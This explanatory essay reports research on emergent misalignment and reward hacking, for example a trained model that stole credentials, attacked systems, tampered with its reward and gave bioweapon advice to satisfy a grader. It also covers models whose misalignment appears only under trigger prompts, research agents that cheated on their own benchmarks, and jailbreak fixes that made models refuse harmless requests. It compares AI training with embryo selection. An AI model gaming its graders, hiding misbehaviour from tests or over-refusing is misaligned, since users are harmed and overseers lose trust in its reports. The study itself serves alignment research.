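In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to other, often worse kinds.

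The original experiment had two controls. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because its models learned to write insecure code, just as the misaligned models did. Broad misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

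The size of the effect varies a lot between models. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the training on an open model, Olmo 32B, average misalignment rose by only about 4 percentage points.

### When cheating on tests spreads

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a high reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that exits before the tests can fail. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks in its training environments also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

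In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the British researchers Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models. They first trained models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the tricks, then gave them programming tasks on which the tricks worked. A control run used the same training with the tricks disabled. They measured misbehavior with six tests, including one in which the model could frame a colleague. The last column of the table is derived from the published figures.

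| Training run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

In the first run, one test accounts for about 85% of the average. Someone who read only the average would think misbehavior had spread much more widely than it did.

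Golechha and colleagues call the spread inconsistent. The increase in misalignment over the control was clear for Olmo 32B but less certain for Olmo 7B, partly because the 7B control also became slightly more misaligned. Two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models never learned the tricks from the documents alone. Both learned the tricks when the prompt also described them, but the larger model became less misaligned than before. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so researchers need to repeat the tests after every stage of training.

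A larger experiment at Anthropic produced more severe misconduct. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude Opus in 80 of the company's environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks.

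But the model appeared well behaved on tests with no obvious grader or no reward for misbehaving. OpenAI calls behavior that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards "reward-seeking", and notes that several companies' frontier models reason explicitly about graders during training. A reward-seeking model can pass ordinary ethical questions and still do serious harm to get a high score.

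Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviors, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

### Shared directions and pleiotropy

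A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A direction is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. If one direction affects many behaviors, then training that moves the model along it will change all of them:

change in a behavior ≈ shift along the direction × effect of the direction on that behavior

Suppose training on insecure code shifts a model by 2 units along one direction, and each unit adds 3 percentage points to its rate of dangerous medical advice. That rate would then rise by about 6 points, even though no training example mentioned medicine. The direction acts like a genetic variant that affects several traits separately, which is called horizontal pleiotropy.

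*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on different kinds of bad behavior shift in nearly the same direction, possibly because general misbehavior is easier to learn than a narrow exception. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether such directions help cause misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. It found a small set of directions that four unrelated domains shared and that existed before the harmful training. Blocking these directions during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without any harmful training, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

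These directions may come from fiction and other human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful training strengthens internal features associated with sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature caused a normal model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fictional characters who do one bad thing usually do others, so a model could learn to associate bad behaviors with one another.

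*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations based on a malicious "persona" because they treat the model too much like a person. It argues that the effect is ordinary generalization, and that researchers should study it by measuring how similar the training data look to the original model. The two accounts are compatible, since the generalization could happen through a shared direction. The evidence for a common mechanism is incomplete. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found three internal locations shared by separately trained models, but swapping activations between models at those locations only partly reproduced the effect.

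If the relevant directions exist before training, developers should be able to forecast side effects, as geneticists do from a genetic correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' activations on the test questions before any harmful training. These activations predicted how misaligned the answers to each question would be after that training. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a related proposal to check how far a dataset would push a model along known trait directions and flag suspicious data before training.

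The AI evidence is stronger than a genetic correlation in one respect, because researchers can remove a direction from a model and see how its behaviour changes. But the analogy is loose, because the same trained behaviour can have different side effects in different contexts, as the educational control showed.

### Breaking the link

Blocking the shared directions throughout training removed the side effect in the Qwen experiment, but editing the model's parameters after training did not. Developers also have simpler methods, but most of them seem to work on the original test and then fail on a different one.

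The most obvious remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the standard questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned answers, normal prompt | Misaligned answers, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
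| 20% | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The models looked safe on the standard test even when nine tenths of their training data was insecure code. The misalignment remained, but it appeared only when the prompt resembled that data. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

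Training on 10,000 good examples after the bad ones gave a similar result. So did the educational control, which had looked harmless in the original study. GPT-4.1 trained on that data became misaligned when test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

Inoculation prompting means stating in the training prompts that the bad behavior is allowed, so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave in general. It prevented misalignment on ordinary prompts, but similar statements could later trigger misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but remained when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning.

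*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. After subsequent training on risky advice, 17% of answers outside that domain were misaligned, compared with 41% without inoculation. Inoculation prompting did about as well outside the domain and better within it.

These methods are still worth using because they usually reduce misalignment even when a trigger is present. But tests should include prompts that resemble the training data. Otherwise, a good result may only mean that the side effect has become harder to find.

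### Scoring several behaviors at once

Like dairy breeders, AI developers can score several traits together. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For most of the study, the agents worked on one failure at a time and used three to five benchmarks for each. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

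share achieved = (new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result)

The agents' goal was the geometric mean of these shares, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the two shares multiplied together. A method that achieves 90% on one benchmark and nothing on the other has an ordinary average of 45% but a geometric mean of zero, whereas 40% on both gives a geometric mean of 40%. The selection index in animal breeding adds traits up, so a large gain in one can offset neglect of another, which is much harder with a geometric mean.

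Scoring the agents on only one benchmark worked badly. In one trial, they tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the documents it was reading. The best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the scored benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark of the same failure and −11.9% on a third, where it made the failure worse. In a trial on jailbreaks, the easiest way to raise the score was to make the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

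Results were much better with several benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most methods also did better in audits, in which another AI model tries to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation. These are favorable correlated responses, but only between different measures of the same failure.

A higher-scoring method did not always produce a safer model. On an audit of deception where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the agents' ranking raised that to 8.1. One near the middle lowered it to 5.4 and the top method to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues also caught 39 attempts by the agents to cheat among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had retested the same model to get a better score by chance.

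Chen and colleagues then scored ten kinds of failure together in week-long runs on two larger models, to see whether fixing one failure worsens another. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for one model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the other. About a third of the first model's trained versions and over 60% of the second's improved on all ten kinds of failure. The failures thus resemble common diseases, where lowering the risk of one usually lowers the risk of others or leaves it unchanged.

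An eleventh behavior, refusing harmless requests, got worse. The researchers had expected this and rejected any version that refused such requests significantly more often than the original model. For the first model, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on the combined score but failed this check. The best version that passed reached only 21.6. Holding refusals steady therefore removed more than half of the improvement the agents had found, whereas holding autism liability steady in the embryo example removed about a tenth of the gain in IQ. A longer search might find a way to keep more of the improvement.

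Even the winning version's rating for unnecessary refusals rose slightly, from 1.011 to 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, and it only just passed the check. The check rejects only increases that are clearly larger than measurement error, and choosing the best of hundreds of versions favors those close to that limit. If developers repeated the process and compared each new model only with the previous one, these small increases could add up, much as small correlated responses do over generations of breeding.

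## Unmeasured traits and the limits of the comparison between embryos and AI

Parents can add a trait to a selection index only if somebody can score it. Kindness and good judgment have no usable polygenic score, so selection on ability could lower them without anyone noticing. The AI safety researcher Caleb Biddulph raised this worry in *People who want genius superbabies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong between late January 2025 and late January 2026. Biddulph feared that selecting for IQ might produce the human equivalent of a "benchmaxxed LLM with amazing test scores but terrible vibes". A "benchmaxxed" large language model (LLM) is tuned to do well on standard tests at the expense of whatever they leave out.

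### The argument from unmeasured traits

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), makes the argument in general terms, treating selection on a polygenic score as an instance of Goodhart's law. Strong selection may raise the score without raising the trait. The trait may be associated with a good life among ordinary people but not at extreme values. Pushing far outside the normal range may also damage something else. The essay lists possible harms without ranking them and warns that some are implausible.

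Benson-Tilsen adds that wisdom and kindness may be too hard to measure to build polygenic scores for, in which case parents couldn't give them any weight when choosing an embryo. If the variants that raise the selected traits also lower kindness, selection will reduce it.

The difficulty of measuring a trait is no evidence about its correlation with ability, so selecting for ability could just as well increase kindness. One reply in the thread quotes possible reasons to expect harm, such as very intelligent people being isolated, or overconfident because few others correct them. But these would be effects of ability itself, so they should already be visible in very able people. Williams and colleagues found such people less isolated than average.

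The sickle-cell variant is a better example of a hidden harm from selection. Two copies cause a severe anemia, but one copy protects against malaria. Benson-Tilsen points out that a GWAS in a country without malaria might find the variant mildly harmful, and selection would then remove the protection. More volunteers from that country wouldn't reveal the benefit. Kindness is easier to study, because GWAS volunteers have opportunities to be kind and their friends can rate how kind they are.

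As with best-of-n sampling, choosing one of ten embryos can't make any harm more than ten times as likely, even in a trait nobody has measured. If an unknown combination of variants makes one child in 10,000 dangerously callous, at most one in 1,000 selected children will be. This limit doesn't help with common outcomes, since ten times 20% is more than 100%. Predicting those requires knowing their genetic correlation with the trait being selected for.

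### Small correlations and many genomes

The thread's main reply is that IQ correlates only weakly with known personality traits, mostly below 0.3. At a correlation of 0.25, a person four standard deviations above average in IQ would be expected to differ from the average by one standard deviation in the other trait. For the best of ten embryos, the expected shift would be about 0.12 standard deviations. These figures use correlations between observed traits, whereas selection changes only the genetic part, but the forecasts from genetic correlations were no larger.

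But "vibes" may combine many traits. Suppose ten unrelated traits each have a correlation of −0.1 with ability. Their sum then has a correlation of −0.1 × √10 = −0.32, so personality could worsen overall by more than any one questionnaire shows. This requires all ten correlations to be unfavorable. If their signs are random, the sum typically has a correlation of only about 0.1 in either direction.

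The same reply tentatively suggests that different traits mostly involve different variants. The MiXeR results contradict this, since ability and autism share thousands of variants whose effects partly cancel out. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay from a gene-editing start-up, argues that gene editors can measure and allow for most trade-offs, but not those involving immune variants that protect against rare plagues. That is reasonable for two diseases with good data, but nobody can calculate a trade-off with a trait such as kindness unless it has been measured.

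*People who want genius superbabies* also replies that many different genomes give the same score. Suppose IQ were the sum of 10,000 fair coin flips, with each head adding a little. The standard deviation would be 50 heads, or 15 IQ points, so 50 extra points would take about 167 more heads. If geneticists knew 1,000 of the coins, an average person would have about 500 tails among them, and there would be more than 10¹³⁰ ways to choose which 167 to turn over.

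This helps only people who know which of those ways are harmless. Suppose 60% of the known coins lower kindness by one unit when they change to heads, and 40% raise it by one. Turning 167 of them to heads at random lowers kindness by 167 × 0.2 = 33 units on average, and nearly every possible set lowers it. The argument therefore shows only that parents could protect a trait they can score, and even then a couple with ten embryos has only ten genomes to choose from.

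Large genetic changes can also overshoot the best value. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* compares genes to the settings of a machine-learning system. Suppose some setting in the brain works best at 10, an average person has 8, and each of ten variants raises it by 1. Adding one or two variants helps, but adding all ten takes the setting to 18. Testing variants singly or in pairs would not reveal the danger. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of Robert Wadlow, who was almost nine feet tall, about 15 standard deviations above the male average, and died at 22 after circulation problems. A hormonal abnormality caused Wadlow's height, so the case is only suggestive. Selection among ten embryos doesn't come close to such extremes.

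### Can people see the problem and undo it?

Several participants reply that people with high scores already exist, so anyone can observe them. The sibling comparisons do this formally, but only for the traits researchers have measured. Everyday experience covers more traits, and one participant's impression is that people with 10 more IQ points aren't worse in other ways. But everyday experience reveals only large effects. People would probably notice if most very able people had "terrible vibes", but nobody would notice if selection lowered kindness by 0.08 standard deviations, because a selected person would then be less kind than a comparable unselected one only about 52% of the time.

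Biddulph objects that society can't take these children back once they exist. One reply, that regression to the mean would remove most of the effects in a generation, is too optimistic. The children of exceptional people are usually less exceptional because their parents also benefited from luck or circumstances that they don't pass on. But the gain from embryo selection is genetic, and a child's expected genetic value is the average of its parents' genetic values.

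Selecting the best of ten embryos is expected to add 7.3 IQ points. If the selected child has children with an average partner, those children inherit about 3.7 of the points, and the grandchildren about 1.8. If partners' genetic values for ability correlate at 0.37, as they do for schooling, the children inherit about 5.0. If both partners come from selected embryos, their children inherit all 7.3. Any genetic side effects fade at the same rate.

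Biddulph also argues that if the whole world gained 10 IQ points per generation, the first selected generation would want children like themselves and refuse to go back. Going back would be biologically easy at first, because choosing embryos leaves most of the unselected variants in the population. But people with altered values would be judging whether the change was good. A shift of 0.08 standard deviations in kindness would hardly affect that judgment, since the old and new distributions would overlap by about 97%. After ten generations of equal shifts, the overlap would fall to 69%.

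A separate worry is that a small group could still shape society. Supporters hope that a few thousand enhanced people will solve AI alignment but not gain enough influence to change society's values, and Biddulph notices a tension between these hopes. How serious this is depends on the size of the IQ gain. The table assumes average parents and a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Group | Average IQ | Expected number above 145 | Expected number above 175 |
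|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unselected children | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| 3,000 children, each the best of ten embryos | 107 | 18 | 0 |
| 3,000 children with 50 points added by editing | 150 | 1,900 | 140 |
| 340 million people, about the US population | 100 | 460,000 | 100 |

The selected children would be few compared with the many people who are already as able, whereas edited children could outnumber everyone else at the very top. *How to Make Superbabies* projects the 50-point gain for 500 edits but says that editing embryos directly allows perhaps five. The essay's author had already conceded some errors when a commenter calculated that they inflated the projected gains by about half. The author expected better predictors to roughly cancel this out.

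Jude Stiel expects children to become blander for another reason: parents will deliberately select against autism, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Most of the brilliant and creative people Stiel has met have a personal or family history of at least one of these. This is an anecdote, and the evidence linking talent to psychosis is mixed. But a small shift in the average has a larger effect at the extremes. If every couple lowered their children's liability to one of these conditions by 0.10 standard deviations, the number of children more than two standard deviations above today's average would fall by about a fifth. Parents who use an index to prevent one side effect could therefore make children blander.

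### Where embryos and AI systems differ

A couple selects an embryo once, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model many times, and each change builds on the last. If each of 1,000 updates raises the odds of some behavior by 1%, the odds rise by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A behavior that occurred once in a million answers would then occur in about 2% of them. Training can therefore damage an unmeasured trait far more than one round of embryo selection can.

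A selected embryo also has a genome that the same parents could have produced without selection. In the comments on *How to Make Superbabies*, one participant estimates that 99% of people are kind or at least harmless, and considers even the harmless ones far better aligned than an AI. Another expects at least 20% of Americans to support active efforts to harm the commenter or people the commenter cares about. Neither offers data, but a couple choosing between embryos doesn't need to settle the disagreement, because the child they would have had without selection would also be human. AI developers lack this reassurance because training can produce behavior that no earlier model showed.

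An AI system in training can learn what its scorer rewards and exploit the scorer's mistakes, whereas an embryo can't respond to its score. *Against Proxy* describes both reward hacking and wireheading, where an agent manipulates its own reward signal. Companies can still design a polygenic score to look good in advertisements, but that problem comes from the sellers rather than the embryos.

Testing is much easier in AI. A critic of the proposal in *New cause area human intelligence amplification* notes that an enhanced child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. AI developers can write a test for a neglected behavior today and discard any model that does badly on it. This advantage is smaller if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

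A company can run many copies of one model, and all of them share its flaws. Different couples' embryos carry different variants, so the side effects of selection vary from child to child, although a widely used polygenic score could still shift the average across children. A model's flaws are also easier to fix, because the company can replace every copy it controls with an earlier version, though not the copies other people have downloaded. Embryo selection can't be reversed after a child is born.

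Commenters also disagree about self-improvement. One says humans are "very far from fooming", meaning they can't rapidly make themselves more and more capable. Another replies that humans have driven many species to extinction anyway. Those extinctions are a reason to worry about a large, highly enhanced population, but they give little reason to worry about one child with 7 extra IQ points.

### Which lessons carry over

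Choosing one of ten embryos is more like picking the best of ten ordinary answers from a model than like tuning the model heavily to score well on benchmarks, because tuning changes the model itself. Heavy tuning is more like many generations of breeding or hundreds of genetic edits. The table shows how well the lessons from genetics apply to AI.

| Lesson from genetics | Choosing among a few outputs | Reinforcement learning |
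|---|---|---|
| Multiply the strength of selection by the correlation to forecast a side effect | Works if the correlation comes from answers to the same prompt | At best a rough guide to small changes |
| Selecting one of n makes no outcome more than n times as likely | Holds exactly | Doesn't hold |
| Compare close relatives to remove background differences | Compare answers to the same prompt | Compare a trained copy with a control copy |
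| Add a neglected trait to the index | Works if the new score is accurate | Helps, but the model may learn to exploit the new score |
| Study existing high scorers before selecting | Read the top-scoring answers | Not enough, because training can create new behavior |

The straight-line forecast is less reliable for reinforcement learning partly because behavior can change abruptly. A commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* argues that the behavior of trained agents won't vary smoothly with small changes in reward, and suggests that genes for personality may work similarly. Another objects that personality is heritable, which is hard to explain if small genetic differences have chaotic effects. This is a good objection about genes, but it isn't evidence that an agent's behavior changes smoothly with its reward.

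Some reasons for reassurance about embryo selection don't apply to either kind of AI selection. A couple knows roughly what to expect from any child because they know how kind people ordinarily are, but this tells a developer little about a model. The side effects of selecting an embryo are also diluted over generations, because the selected person passes on only half of their DNA and their partner supplies the rest. But a developer who starts the next model from an exact copy of the last one begins with all of its side effects.
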